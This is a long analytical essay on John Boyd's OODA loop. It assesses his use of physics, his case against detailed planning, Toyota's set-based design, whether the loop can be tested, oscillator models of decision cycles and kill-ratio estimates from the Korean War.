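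Werner Heisenberg showed in 1927 that nobody can know both the position and the velocity of a particle exactly. Boyd took this to mean that observers disturb what they observe, and that confusion grows as the distinction between observer and observed disappears. But the effect is smaller for heavier objects. If a physicist locates an electron to within the width of an atom, its velocity is uncertain by at least 580 kilometres per second. For a ten-tonne fighter located to within a millimetre, the minimum uncertainty is about 5 × 10⁻³⁶ metres per second. Quantum mechanics therefore doesn't explain why a reconnaissance flight can change what an enemy does.

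Boyd's argument depends most on the third principle, the second law of thermodynamics. It holds that entropy, roughly the disorder of a physical system, never decreases in a system that exchanges nothing with its surroundings. Boyd defined entropy to include confusion and a low capacity for action. He then argued that people who keep refining a closed set of concepts will become more confused, and their concepts will match reality less and less. This applies a law about physical systems to thought by using the same word for both. Physicists measure entropy in units of energy per degree of temperature, and nobody has a way to measure a person's confusion in those units.

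A simpler explanation is that closed concepts drift away from reality when reality changes, and an active opponent can change it on purpose. A street map in a locked drawer goes out of date only when the town builds new roads. Boyd came close to this explanation in "Conceptual Spiral", where he wrote that people who build a theory from one range of experience find it harder and harder to deal with events that move outside that range. This explanation is easier to defend than the thermodynamic one, and it implies that some concepts need revising much more often than others.

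In *Far from Analogies*, Richards (2017) denies that Boyd reasoned by analogy. He argues that Boyd applied broad forms of the three principles directly to people's concepts and took only the influence of the observer from Heisenberg. These broad forms lack the certainty of the original results. To prove his claim, Boyd would have needed to define a measure of mismatch and show that it must rise whenever people refine their concepts without outside information. Richards grants that Boyd did not present his conclusions as mathematical proofs.

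This matters for the tempo argument, in which a slower side becomes steadily more confused until it collapses. In "The Strategic Game of ? and ?", Boyd combined the three principles with the YF-16 and YF-17 flight tests and concluded that a faster tempo can "fold adversary back inside himself", cutting the opponent off from events until it can no longer cope. A headquarters too busy to look outside may well go wrong in this way, but the physics adds no evidence that it will. Boyd could also make his case without the physics, as Richards finds none of the three principles in "Patterns of Conflict" or in the briefing that contains the diagram.

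### When a wrong picture bends observation

The arrow from orientation back to observation can also do harm. Orientation affects where people look and how they interpret what they see, so a wrong picture can lead them to collect support for it. Spinney calls this *incestuous amplification* and compares it to placing a microphone next to its own loudspeaker. Feedback from the outside world normally corrects errors as they arise. But only observation and action connect the loop to the outside world, so if orientation distorts what people observe, the correction never reaches them.

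Speed can then make the error worse. Suppose an intelligence officer is 60 per cent sure that an attack will come from the north, but it will come from the south. The reports she receives fit either direction equally well, but she reads each one as twice as likely if the attack is coming from the north. After a day, she is 96 per cent sure of the north if she reviews a report every six hours, and 99 per cent sure if she reviews one every four hours.

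Her bias doesn't always win, though. In the second row of this table, each report is three times as likely if the attack is coming from the south. Her bias makes the evidence look only half as strong, but it still points the right way:

| What the reports show | Belief in the north at the start | After a day, one report every 6 hours | After a day, one report every 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing either way | 60% | 96% | 99% |
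| Strong evidence for the south | 60% | 23% | 12% |

Going through the loop faster corrects an error sooner when the evidence is stronger than the bias, but deepens the error when the bias is stronger. Speeding up is therefore a poor remedy for ambiguous information. The officer would gain more from a colleague who doesn't share her starting belief. A closely trained team may not include one, because the shared understanding that lets its members act without discussion can also give them the same blind spots.

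Spinney lists several historical examples, including French faith in the Maginot Line in 1940, American body counts in Vietnam and the belief in 2003 that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction. The Iraq case fits his idea well, since the US Senate Intelligence Committee reported in 2004 that analysts had treated ambiguous evidence of weapons programmes as conclusive and played down contrary evidence. These cases show that orientation can distort observation, but not that a faster cycle made the distortion worse. Spinney also chose them knowing how they ended.

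He also includes a counterexample. In 1887 the physicist Albert Michelson and the chemist Edward Morley tried to measure the Earth's motion through the ether, a substance that physicists believed filled space and carried light. They expected to detect this motion and had calculated how far a pattern of light and dark bands should shift when they turned their instrument. The shift they saw was less than a twentieth of that. Because they had committed to a number beforehand, they could hardly read the result as a success. Finding a better concept took another eighteen years, until Einstein published a theory that did without the ether in 1905.

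## What plans do, and which kind Boyd opposed

People notice the unexpected more easily when they have written down what they expect, so a plan can help an organisation in the way a prediction helped Michelson and Morley. Boyd has a reputation as an opponent of planning, but people use the word for at least four things, and his objections apply mainly to one of them.

### Four things people call planning

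Take a hospital preparing for a mass-casualty event, one that brings in more injured people than its staff can treat in the normal way.

A hospital's managers might base a timetable on a forecast that a crash on the nearby railway will injure 40 people and that ambulances will bring the worst cases first. In the timetable, the first patient arrives after 30 minutes, an operating theatre is free after 45, and a second surgical team is ready after 60. If the crash goes as they expect, nobody wastes time. But after real disasters, people with minor injuries often reach hospital first, because they make their own way there. They fill the emergency department before the ambulances come, and every later entry in the timetable is wrong. Timetables are safer for events the hospital controls, such as the monthly test of its generator.

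The managers could instead write a menu of responses to named contingencies. If casualties have chemicals on their skin, staff wash them outside before letting them in. If the power fails, staff move patients on ventilators to the wards that the generator supplies. A menu saves thinking time, provided that staff recognise which entry applies, but it works badly when contingencies occur together. Ten contingencies need ten entries, but they can occur in 1,013 combinations of two or more. For example, the managers may not have noticed that the outdoor showers run on mains electricity and would stop working in a power failure.

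A plan can also be a commitment. The hospitals in a region might agree that one of them takes burns patients and another takes children. Ambulance crews can then set off without phoning around first, even if a better division of patients was possible. If one hospital changes its mind partway through, even for good reasons, crews may arrive to find no staff ready for their patients.

Managers can also bind themselves, for example by agreeing to cancel planned operations as soon as the ambulance service reports 20 casualties. That report is a *trigger*, a condition agreed in advance that starts a prepared action. Without it, managers would be tempted to wait for better information while surgeons began operations lasting several hours. The drawback is that they will sometimes cancel operations unnecessarily.

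Finally, the work of planning can be useful even if nobody opens the finished document. Suppose the staff work out how to call in 120 colleagues at night. One switchboard operator, at two minutes a call, needs four hours. If everyone who gets a call phones three more people, the news reaches all 120 within 24 minutes. The slow switchboard would have hampered the response to any large emergency, whether or not it resembled the railway crash. Surgeons and ambulance managers who argue over a plan also learn how the others work. A hospital that buys its plan from a consultant misses most of these benefits.

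The old maxim that plans fail on contact with the enemy is a fair warning about timetables, but it is little help with the other parts of a plan.

### Boyd's case against detailed control

Boyd opened his briefing "Organic Design for Command and Control" with four failures. Two were real operations, the 1975 evacuation of Saigon and the 1980 attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran (Desert I). The other two, Nifty Nugget and Proud Spirit, were exercises in mobilising for a major war. He complained that the armed forces had responded by asking for more sensors, computers and satellites, all tied into one giant system. Boyd wanted to work on how people understand each other instead. Near the end, he added other examples, including the Battle of the Somme in 1916, and blamed them all on a rigid "top-down mentality".

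His slides don't explain how top-down control caused these failures, and that explanation fits some cases better than others. It fits the Somme best. On the first day, British guns moved on to the next German line at fixed times, even where machine guns had kept the infantry from taking the first one. The barrage plan was a timetable in the hospital's sense, with no way to correct it.

Desert I is a less clear case. The planners had decided beforehand that the mission needed at least six helicopters. Eight set out, but only five were fit to continue, so the mission was aborted. During the withdrawal a helicopter hit a transport aircraft, and eight men died. Top-down control had little to do with the mechanical failures, and the six-helicopter minimum was a commitment that worked as the planners intended. But the official review criticised the lack of a full rehearsal by units from different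 services, which supports Boyd's emphasis on shared experience.

Nifty Nugget is, if anything, evidence for planning. The exercise showed that different agencies' plans for moving troops and supplies did not fit together, and the following year the Pentagon set up an agency to coordinate deployments. One of the main reasons to hold an exercise is to find such problems before a war.

Boyd made a better argument in "Patterns of Conflict" that does not depend on these cases. Each level of an organisation has its own loop, and the loop takes longer at higher levels because people there have more events to consider. If the lower levels have to wait for the higher ones, everyone moves at the pace of the slowest level. A triage nurse who can settle each problem in 2 minutes settles 30 an hour. If she has to wait 20 minutes for a control room to answer each one, she settles three.

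Simply leaving everyone alone would not solve this. Boyd warned that variety and speed end in chaos without harmony and initiative, and that harmony and initiative end in rigid uniformity without variety and speed.

### Mission orders and the years behind them

Boyd's alternative was *mission orders*, which state the purpose and leave the method to the subordinate. Boyd took the idea from the German army and described it as a contract. The subordinate agrees to serve the superior's intent, and the superior agrees to give the subordinate wide freedom in how to do so. Before agreeing, the subordinate may object that the task is impossible or that the resources are too small.

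*Commander's intent* is the purpose behind an order. The hospital's director could tell the nurse in charge which patients to put in which rooms, or he could tell her that the operating theatres must stay free for people who would otherwise die within the hour. Knowing this, she can send the lightly injured to the canteen if they arrive first, without asking anyone.

Boyd admitted that a contract between two people does not coordinate a large group. According to him, the Germans addressed this with a *Schwerpunkt*, or focus of main effort, which everybody knows and supports. In a hospital whose focus is the operating theatres, for example, porters and laboratory staff serve them first even when the telephones are down.

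Superiors still need to know what is happening. Boyd illustrated this with the military historian Martin van Creveld's description of Yeshayahu Gavish, an Israeli general in the war of June 1967. Gavish flew between units by helicopter, listened to his subordinates' radio networks and had staff follow two of his divisions and report to him. He once corrected an "entirely false" picture of the battle that was forming at a subordinate's headquarters. Boyd accepted the need for good communications but objected to commanders who used them to direct every detail. He ended the briefing by proposing a new title for it, "Appreciation and Leadership".

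None of this is quick to set up. Boyd quoted the German general Günther Blumentritt, who attributed the system to officers with "exactly the same training during the long years of peace". Building such shared experience is a *long-lead measure*, a preparation that nobody can complete during a crisis.

In *Boyd's OODA Loop*, Richards (2020) gives the more recent example of David Marquet, a submarine captain who completed missions with almost no explicit commands because his crew already shared an understanding of how to do the work properly. Richards also lists exceptions. He says that nuclear weapons, money and legal compliance need explicit rules, that leaders should state the mission and its limits at the start, and that some subordinates need detailed management because they lack experience. Blood transfusions are a similar case, since hospital staff follow a written check however well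 they know one another.

Boyd, then, opposed rigid timetables that superiors impose. He quoted the eighteenth-century French general Pierre de Bourcet, who wanted a plan to have several branches, so that a commander could switch to another before the enemy had time to consider it. Such a plan is a menu of options, and commander's intent is a commitment to a purpose. Planning together is one way to build the shared experience that Boyd wanted.

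People outside the team still need stricter orders, as Boyd conceded that strangers do. Ambulance crews from another county, for example, need written instructions on which entrance to use.

### Improving a process and facing an opponent

Many managers improve their processes with the plan-do-check-act cycle, which grew out of the work of the physicist Walter Shewhart and the quality expert W. Edwards Deming. A team plans a change, predicts its effect, tries it, checks the result against the prediction, and then adopts or alters the change. The hospital could test its telephone chain one evening, expecting to reach everyone in 24 minutes. If the calls take 50 minutes because many people don't pick up, the team can give each person a second caller and try again.

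Plan-do-check-act looks much like the simple four-step OODA loop, and Richards presented the two as similar in a 1989 briefing for the aircraft maker Lockheed. In *The OODA Loop and Lean*, Richards and Rivera now argue that the two cycles "do different jobs". Plan-do-check-act is a method for testing and improving a process. The OODA loop describes how a person or an organisation deals with surroundings in which others are also adapting.

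The difference matters most when someone else sets the pace. The hospital can repeat its telephone test next week under much the same conditions, but an opponent will have changed by then. Still, plan-do-check-act and the OODA loop have a lot in common, since Boyd labelled decision a hypothesis and action a test. Richards reconciles them by treating plan-do-check-act as one way to add to the implicit repertoire.

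Boyd saw a limit to any cycle that stays inside a process. In a note of May 1992, which Richards and Rivera found among his papers, he wrote that nobody can maintain or reduce the variation in a process from within it. This is doubtful as a general law, because much depends on what counts as part of the process. But a team can certainly perfect the wrong thing, as the hospital would if it got its calls down to 20 minutes every time without noticing that every storm floods the road its staff take to work.

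### Deciding later at Toyota

Boyd studied Toyota's factories closely, but the more surprising evidence about timing comes from its design offices. In *The Second Toyota Paradox*, a 1995 paper in MIT Sloan Management Review, the engineer Alan Ward, the sociologist Jeffrey Liker and two colleagues reported that Toyota developed cars quickly even though it delayed decisions and gave suppliers firm specifications very late.

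A follow-up, MIT Sloan Management Review's *Toyota's Principles of Set-Based Concurrent Engineering* (1999), explains how. Most carmakers chose one promising design early and fixed its problems as they appeared, and each fix could cause trouble for another department. Toyota kept several designs going and dropped the weaker ones as test results came in. For a car's air conditioning, a supplier typically began with five to seven ideas. Toyota cut these to three or four by the time it approved the car's styling, then to two, then to one. Engineers at one of the supplier's American customers picked a favourite almost at once and later ordered changes, some late and costly. Body design took several months less at Toyota than at Chrysler.

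A rough calculation shows when this approach saves time. Suppose that developing one design takes six months, that developing three side by side takes eight, and that a team starts again if everything fails:

| Chance that any one design works | One design at a time, on average | Three designs side by side, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 15 months, 2.5 designs | 10 months, 3.8 designs |
| 80% | 7.5 months, 1.3 designs | 8 months, 3 designs |

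Keeping options open always means more work, and here it saves time only when the first guess is likely to be wrong. The 1999 article cites a study of car climate-control systems with a compatible result: revising a single design may be best when feedback is fast, rework is cheap and the first guess is good.

Deciding late also took a lot of preparation. Toyota's engineers kept a checklist for every major part, recording what they knew how to design and build. They usually settled the transmission at the start, because it is expensive and slow to develop, but could leave the exhaust system open until months before production. Denso, a supplier, kept a conventional design in reserve and set a date as the trigger for switching to it if a more radical design was not working. Departments stayed within the range of options they had announced, so that others could get on with their own work.

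Toyota's overall schedule was rigid. The company could keep to it because it controlled most of the events in it, whereas an army or an emergency department does not control most of the events it faces. The researchers cautioned that a company will not improve just by waiting until the last minute. Richards concludes that a company saves time by making decisions it never has to revisit.

The evidence has weaknesses. For the 1995 article, the researchers asked 15 suppliers about 18 product lines, and they interviewed fewer senior people at other carmakers than at Toyota. Liker (2021), in *Front-Load Your Design Process By Using Set-Based Design*, recalls that Ward had his theory before the researchers went to Japan, so they were looking for a company that fitted it. Mazda and Nissan did not work that way, and the researchers were dejected by the time they reached Toyota, where a manager drew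 Ward's process on the board.

Toyota also differed in other ways, such as the decades it spent preparing its chief engineers. Development times are hard to compare because companies start measuring them at different points. The studies show that a company can decide late and still develop products quickly, but not how much of Toyota's speed came from deciding late.

### A slower cycle for strategy

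The best case for deliberation comes from two of Boyd's admirers, the retired Marine officers Greenwood and Hoffman. Their *Evolving the OODA Loop for Strategy* (March 2025) argues that strategy needs a different cycle from tactics. A fighter pilot usually knows what the problem is, but strategists have to work it out first, and a fast answer to the wrong question may take years to undo. Strategists also depend on allies, specialists and civilian departments, who need to understand a decision before they can carry it out, so a commander who decides in an afternoon may still have to wait months for everyone else. A strategic mistake can also endanger far more than the mission, including democratic government, the world economy and a country's ability to sustain a long war.

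Greenwood and Hoffman therefore changed each of Boyd's steps:

| Boyd's step | Their step | What they added |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Discovery | An active search for what drives and limits the adversary, and for political limits on one's own side |
| Orientation | Design | An agreed definition of the problem, then several possible approaches that staff test in war games |
| Decision | Decision | An explicit judgement of the risks by the official who approves the strategy |
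| Action | Dissemination and monitoring | An explanation of the reasoning to those who must act on it, and regular checks on whether the strategy is working |

Boyd would have accepted the slower pace, since he thought loops take longer at higher levels. In effect, he disagreed with Greenwood and Hoffman about what to write down. They want planners to spell out risks and keep track of their assumptions, while Boyd thought the secret of a good command system lay in what people could leave unstated.

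A strategy that outlasts its authors needs a written record, because implicit understanding works only while the people who share it stay together. For example, officers spent 35 years developing War Plan Orange, the American plan for a war with Japan. In that time, an assumption about which countries will provide bases can become false without anyone checking it, and whoever made it may have retired.

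Greenwood and Hoffman don't want anyone to follow that record rigidly. They praise the "Europe First" strategy of the Second World War, under which the United States gave priority to defeating Germany but could still fight in the Pacific. The strategy gave allies a commitment to organise around without fixing the dates of every campaign in advance.

Their cycle is still a proposal. They describe no headquarters that did better by using it, and they concede that experts disagree about what "design" means. They also give no rule for when to stop deliberating, which is a serious gap if an opponent is already acting. Toyota's engineers had a workable rule. They set the deadline for choosing each part by how much time that part needed, so they chose the transmission first and could choose the exhaust later.

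## Whether the OODA loop is clear enough to test

Boyd's critics doubt that anyone could find an error in the OODA loop, because its users rarely say what they would expect to see if it were false. By comparison, if Toyota's engineers choose a car's transmission by the deadline and the car is still late, the company learns that it set the deadline badly. The critics have several separate complaints, some easier to answer than others.

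### Description, advice and metaphor

People use the loop to describe how the mind works, to advise organisations on how to win, and to describe life in general. The title of a podcast from the US Army War College's War Room, *The OODA loop kinda represents how … humans and organizations learn, grow*, is an example of the broadest use. Boyd encouraged this use, writing on the last slide of his last briefing that the loop and the ideas around it represent a process of "self-organization, emergence, and natural selection".

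Each use of the loop needs its own evidence. As a description, the loop implies that experienced people often act without comparing options, and Klein's interviews with fire commanders could have contradicted this. As advice, it implies that crews who learn to shorten their cycle will do better than similar crews who don't, so a trial that found no difference would count against the advice. No observation could count against the loop as a metaphor. In *Automating the OODA*, Johnson openly treats it as one while criticizing AI in military command. This is legitimate, but it gives no reason to think that faster sides win.

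People go wrong when they use evidence for one use of the loop to support another. For example, every town has to notice a flood before it can respond, but that doesn't mean the town should spend its money on noticing floods sooner rather than on building higher walls.

In *The Use and Misuse of the OODA Loop*, the writer and consultant Venkatesh Rao compares the loop to Sigmund Freud's division of the mind into id, ego and superego. He finds both models perceptive as descriptions, but thinks people turned them into systems before anyone had done the supporting research. He is more critical of the advice to go faster, which he calls the loop's version of turning lead into gold. He suggests going faster in some situations all of the time and in all situations some of the time. That advice can't be tested either until someone specifies which situations he means.

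The comparison with Freud fits orientation better than the rest of the loop. Orientation, like the ego, can't be observed directly, but a researcher can record when a report reached a control room and when an ambulance left.

### What counts as one loop

Jim Storr, a retired British Army officer, criticised the loop in *The Human Face of War* (2009). An army has no single loop that anyone could time, because units of different sizes work at very different speeds. A division, a force of ten thousand soldiers or more, may need over a day to plan and carry out an operation, while a fight between tank platoons may be over in minutes. The platoons don't wait for the division to reach the "act" step.

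Boyd wrote that each level of an army has its own loop and that higher levels take longer, but he gave no rule for comparing two armies. Suppose one army's platoons respond in 2 minutes and its divisions in 24 hours, while the other's platoons take 4 minutes and its divisions 12 hours. Each army is twice as fast as the other at one level, so Boyd's theory yields no prediction until someone decides which level matters.

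Military experts also disagree about the level at which the loop applies. For *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (2023), researchers asked a group of them whether the loop was a good metaphor for operations under a US plan to link the sensors and weapons of all the armed services. Several said yes. One thought it would work for a whole theatre of war, while another saw a possible use for it only in tactics. A third pointed out that the services and their allies each run their own cycles.

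*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes Boyd's loop as broad and open to several interpretations. It also argues that the loop covers the steps one decision-maker takes but leaves out who may authorise what, how levels of command interact and how information moves between them. AI agents make these omissions more serious. An agent that chooses which sources to consult partly determines what the commander knows, often without anyone having decided to give it that power.

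To test the claim that faster units do better, a researcher has to choose, before the contest, a level of command and the events that mark the start and end of the timing. She might time tank platoons from their first sight of an enemy tank to their first shot. If the quicker platoons did no better against equal opponents, the claim would be wrong for platoons, though it might still be right for divisions.

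The four steps of the OODA loop are easy to separate in a simulation, because its designers can decide when observation ends and orientation begins. *Analysis of OODA Loop based on Adversarial for Complex Game Environments* (2022), for example, gives each step its own duration and uses the results of one cycle to decide how much armour to send in the next. The steps are harder to separate in a real tank crew, which observes and orients at the same time.

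### Calling the winner faster afterwards

Commentators often explain a company's failure by saying it couldn't adapt to a changing market. An article published by INFORMS (2010), the professional society for operations research, called this diagnosis "almost a truism", because nobody would be discussing the failure if the company had done well. Historians can make the same mistake with armies, because someone who already knows who won can nearly always find some way in which the winner was quicker.

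The Marine Corps manual *Warfighting* makes a bolder claim, which can be tested. Kratman quotes it at the start of a critique, *Indirectly Mistaken Decision Cycles*. The manual says Boyd argued that a side that consistently completes the cycle faster gains "an advantage that increases with each cycle", because its enemy's reactions become increasingly slow by comparison. A researcher could time both sides' responses throughout an exercise. If the slower side responded at the same speed from start to finish, the claim would be false, even if the faster side won.

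A researcher testing whether faster sides win would have to name the faster side before she learned the result. Suppose she does this for 20 contests between sides of similar strength. If speed makes no difference, the sides she names will win 12 or more of the contests about a quarter of the time, so 12 wins would be weak evidence that speed matters. They would win 15 or more only about 2 per cent of the time. She would have to match the sides for strength because well-trained and well-equipped forces tend to be both stronger and faster.

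### When every result fits

Spinney dealt with the case of a slow winner by saying that it had the quicker loop in Boyd's sense. The 1995 diagram, in which orientation guides both observation and action, makes such answers easier to find. If speed helps only a side that understands the situation, Boyd's defenders have an explanation ready for every outcome:

| | The side wins | The side loses |
|---|---|---|
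| Faster side | Its tempo confused the opponent | It misunderstood the situation |
| Slower side | It understood the situation better, or chose its moment | It could not keep up |

Any of these explanations may be true in a particular case, but they explain nothing when the only evidence that a side misunderstood the situation is that it lost.

A researcher can avoid this by measuring orientation separately. In the 1980s the engineer Mica Endsley developed a test for pilots in which she froze a flight simulator and asked them what was happening around them. An umpire could do the same in a military exercise by stopping the clock every hour and asking each headquarters where the enemy's units were and what they would do next. If sides that answered more accurately and acted sooner kept losing to opponents of equal strength, that would be evidence against even the richer version of Boyd's theory.

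James Hasik's "Beyond the Briefing" (2013) criticizes Boyd's work and legacy on theoretical and practical grounds. Boyd's briefings are part of the problem because he could explain a slide differently each time he presented it.

In *Modern Strategy* (1999), the British-American strategist Colin Gray called the loop grand theory despite its humble appearance, and praised its simplicity and the wide range of situations it covered. Yet The Strategy Bridge, a website named after one of Gray's later books, describes him as "no fan" of Boyd. The breadth that Gray praised also makes the loop hard to test, because a claim that covers everything from a dogfight to a world war rules out very little. The loop can still suggest useful questions, such as whether a government is slow because it observes too little or because it misinterprets what it observes. But it can't show whether the government should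 spend its money on speed or on plans.

### The circle that Boyd never drew

Osinga and Richards reply that the critics have attacked the popular circular version of the loop rather than Boyd's own. Osinga's doctoral thesis, *Science, Strategy and War* (2005), argued that Boyd's subject was adaptation, of which speed is only a part, and that the circle leaves out most of the theory. Armed Forces Journal's *Perspectives looped back in* draws a similar distinction to resolve an earlier dispute, in which Benson and Rotkoff had called the loop inadequate and others had defended it. The article concludes that both sides were right, because the critics meant the circle and the defenders meant Boyd's own drawing. It adds that the US military had been using the wrong version for most of the previous 20 years.

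This reply is fair to Boyd's final version, but Boyd himself used to present the circle in his briefings, so the critics did not invent it. Richards concedes a little more in *Boyd's Really Real OODA Loop* (Slightly East of New, 2012), writing that the circle is "in a sense, built into" the essay "Destruction and Creation". As he reads Boyd, the essay describes a cycle for building concepts, the middle briefings recommend using those concepts in a fight with as little explicit decision-making as possible, and the 1995 drawing combines the two.

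Beakley, in *Boyd, Aerial Combat and the OODA Loop*, answers Storr differently, by disputing his assumptions about how far air combat influenced Boyd's strategic thought. The extent of that influence matters to Boyd's biographers, but it does not settle whether the theory is true, because an idea drawn from either air combat or books could be right or wrong about how army divisions fight.

The richer version is more realistic but harder to test. According to Small Wars Journal, the Swedish psychologist Berndt Brehmer observed that Boyd's drawing has so many feedback paths that it is more a series of stages with several loops among them than a single loop. For example, information can return from decision to observation before anyone has acted, so "completing the cycle" no longer has one clear meaning.

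Rao offers a partial remedy, which is to draw only the arrows that carry significant information in a particular case. He compares the usual drawing to a cookie that contains every ingredient in the kitchen. A traditional washing machine, for instance, needs only decision and action. Each omitted arrow is a claim that others can check. A drawing of a control room with no arrow from observation to orientation is wrong if a surprising report changes the staff's minds. But Rao regards drawing these diagrams as a matter of taste and practice, and says the effort is "rarely as useful as you think".

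### The delays that Brehmer added

Brehmer tried to repair the loop by working out what a command system has to do. His *dynamic OODA loop* of 2005 starts with a mission. Staff collect information, interpret it in light of the mission, form an idea of how to succeed, then plan and issue orders. Units carry out the orders, though friction may change the effects. News of those effects starts the next round, and the loop ends when the staff have accomplished the mission.

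*Agile, Antifragile, Artificial-Intelligence-Enabled, Command and Control* (2021) argues that Boyd's loop puts too much emphasis on speed because it leaves out planning, exit criteria, delays in the system and *command concepts* (the commander's ideas of how to succeed). *Ciberseguridad Inteligente* (2015), a Spanish-language cybersecurity paper, makes the narrower complaint that the loop counts only the time people take to decide.

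Suppose news of a flood takes 15 minutes to reach a control room. Staff take 20 minutes to decide where to send pumps, crews need 40 minutes to get there and set up, and the water takes another 45 minutes to fall. The total is 120 minutes, and halving the decision time would save only 10.

They may even do worse. Once they give an order, they wait 100 minutes for news that it has worked. In the meantime, they make four more decisions if they decide every 20 minutes, and nine if they decide every 10. Unless they allow for the delay, they will keep sending pumps to a flood that the first crew already has under control. People often don't allow for it. In a firefighting simulation that Brehmer and Robert Allard described in 1991, participants did much worse when reports from their fire units arrived late.

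Brehmer's version is easier to test than Boyd's because a researcher can time each delay and predict which improvement will help most. The flood crews take much longer to set up than to decide, so a researcher would predict that halving the set-up time will help more than halving the decision time. The prediction would be wrong if both helped equally. Brehmer's loop also includes planning, so it doesn't support the argument that fast organisations should plan less.

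### Decision-makers as oscillators

Researchers at Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group put the contest between two loops into equations. Kalloniatis and Zuparic (2015), in *Fixed points and stability in the two-network frustrated Kuramoto model*, treat each decision-maker as an *oscillator*, something that goes through the same cycle again and again, like a runner on a circular track. The runner's position on the track is the *phase*, the point in the cycle that the decision-maker has reached. There are two teams, Blue and Red. Members of each team try to stay in step with their colleagues and a certain distance ahead of their opponents. For a member *i* of Blue, the equation is:

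dβᵢ/dt = ωᵢ + σ Σⱼ Bᵢⱼ sin(βⱼ − βᵢ) + ζ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ sin(ρⱼ + φ − βᵢ)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| βᵢ | The phase of Blue member *i*, as an angle |
| dβᵢ/dt | How fast *i* is moving through the cycle |
| ωᵢ | How fast *i* would move through the cycle alone |
| σ | How strongly Blue's members respond to one another |
| Bᵢⱼ | 1 if Blue members *i* and *j* have a link, otherwise 0 |
| ζ | How strongly Blue's members respond to Red |
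| Mᵢⱼ | 1 if *i* faces Red member *j*, otherwise 0 |
| ρⱼ | The phase of Red member *j* |
| φ | The lead that Blue wants over Red |
| Σⱼ | The sum over every *j* |

The first sum keeps Blue together. If a colleague is slightly ahead of *i*, the sine is positive and *i* speeds up; if the colleague is behind, *i* slows down. The second sum pulls *i* towards a point φ ahead of the opponent. Red's equation has the same form, with its own values.

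In the main example, each team has 21 members, and 16 on each side face an opponent. Red's members are slightly faster on average, at 0.551 against Blue's 0.503, but Red tries only to keep level. As long as each team stays in step, the equations reduce to a single one for Blue's actual lead, α:

dα/dt = −0.048 + 0.305 × [sin(φ − α) − sin α]

The −0.048 is Blue's disadvantage in speed. The lead stops changing when the right-hand side equals zero, which gives these results, where 360 degrees is a full cycle:

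| Lead that Blue wants | Lead that Blue gets |
|---|---|
| None | 5 degrees behind |
| 36 degrees | 13 degrees |
| 90 degrees | 39 degrees |
| 148 degrees | 57 degrees |
| 169 degrees | 28 degrees |
| 171 degrees | No steady lead |

Blue's lead grows as it aims further ahead, reaching about a sixth of a cycle at 148 degrees. Beyond that, the lead shrinks. At 171 degrees Red takes the lead and keeps it for a while before the pattern repeats. Blue leads in most of the table even though its members are slower, because they adjust to Red and Red doesn't try to lead.

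In another example, both teams aimed for a lead of 45 degrees, and the researchers gradually strengthened the teams' responses to each other. The Red members who faced Blue synchronized with Blue, while the other five fell out of sync with them and eventually with one another. Red broke up because its members responded more than eight times as strongly to an opponent as to a colleague, while Blue's much stronger internal links kept it together. Red's inability to act as a whole looks like the collapse that Boyd predicted, but Blue was barely ahead at the time.

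*Adversarial decision strategies in multiple network phased oscillators* (Zuparic, Angelova and colleagues, 2020) complicates matters further by adding a neutral Green team, which could stand for the population in an insurgency and does not try to lead anyone. In one set of runs, Blue kept a steady lead over Green as long as Blue aimed to be no more than 107 degrees ahead of Red. Between 107 and 156 degrees, the three teams never settled into a fixed order, and above 156 degrees Green was ahead of Blue. Blue could be first, Green second and Red last only in a very narrow range. Zuparic and colleagues suggest that Blue might accept being behind Green to gain its trust.

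### What the modellers assumed

These results concern which side is ahead in the cycle, not which side wins. To model who wins, later researchers had to choose how much being ahead helps a side, and they chose differently. Ahern and colleagues made a side's weapons useless when it is a quarter of a cycle behind. In *Mathematical modelling of decision cycles in a competitive environment with neutral parties*, McLennan-Smith and colleagues made the leading side three times as effective as the other when it is a quarter of a cycle ahead. Neither group based its figure on measurements of real contests.

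Even when a model rewards the side that leads, other factors sometimes decide the outcome. In one of Ahern and colleagues' runs, losses weakened each side's effort to stay ahead. Blue had slightly more troops left for most of the fight but lost, because Red's members had more links with one another and stayed better synchronized.

The modellers also left out most of what Boyd meant by orientation. A phase measures how far a decision-maker has got through the cycle, not whether they have understood the situation. Under these equations, the deceived defender in Spinney's story could be well ahead while rushing to the wrong place.

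McLennan-Smith and colleagues acknowledge that validating such models "is a challenge", and Zuparic and colleagues say only that researchers may eventually measure the parameters in real organisations. A staff exercise would be a reasonable place to start. Researchers could time each team working alone, estimate how strongly its members respond to one another and to the opposing team, and calculate in advance the point at which aiming for a bigger lead should backfire. If teams that aimed well past that point kept increasing their lead, the equations would be wrong.

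## What air combat and military history show

In a 1977 Air Force interview, Boyd said that history had already provided tests of his theory, and he saw no need to wait for a staff exercise. Two of the cases he relied on were the air war over Korea and the fall of France in 1940, and his admirers later added the Gulf War of 1991. In all three, the winners seem to have acted faster than the losers, but they also had other advantages, some of which had taken months or years to prepare.

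### How many MiGs the F-86s shot down

The US Air Force's final report from the Korean War claimed ten MiG-15s for every F-86 lost. Boyd put the ratio at 11 to 1. He knew that American pilots were generally better trained, but he didn't think training could explain such a large margin between two roughly equal aircraft. He attributed the rest to the F-86's canopy and powered controls. If the real ratio was lower, cycle time has less of a margin to explain.

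Historians have since lowered it, by very different amounts. Werrell, in *Air Superiority in Korea*, sets the 800 MiGs that F-86 pilots claimed against about 100 F-86s lost in air combat, which gives 8 to 1. He adds that China and the Soviet Union admit to losing about 540 aircraft, which would make it 5.4 to 1. Stillion and Perdue (2008), in *Air Combat Past, Present and Future*, put MiG losses at just over 200. Robinson collects other estimates, including one by Douglas Dildy and Warren Thompson and a much lower one by Thomas Cleaver, who dismisses the wartime figure as propaganda:

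| Estimate | MiG-15s lost for each F-86 | MiGs among every 100 aircraft lost |
|---|---|---|
| Final wartime report | 10 | 91 |
| Werrell, using American claims | 8 | 89 |
| Dildy and Thompson | 5.8 | 85 |
| Stillion and Perdue | 1.8 | 64 |
| Cleaver | 1.1 to 1.5 | 52 to 60 |

Most of the disagreement is about MiG losses, but American losses are uncertain too. The Air Force lost more than 200 F-86s and attributed only about half to the enemy. Cleaver objects that the Air Force did not count an aircraft as a combat loss if the pilot got it home, even if it never flew again.

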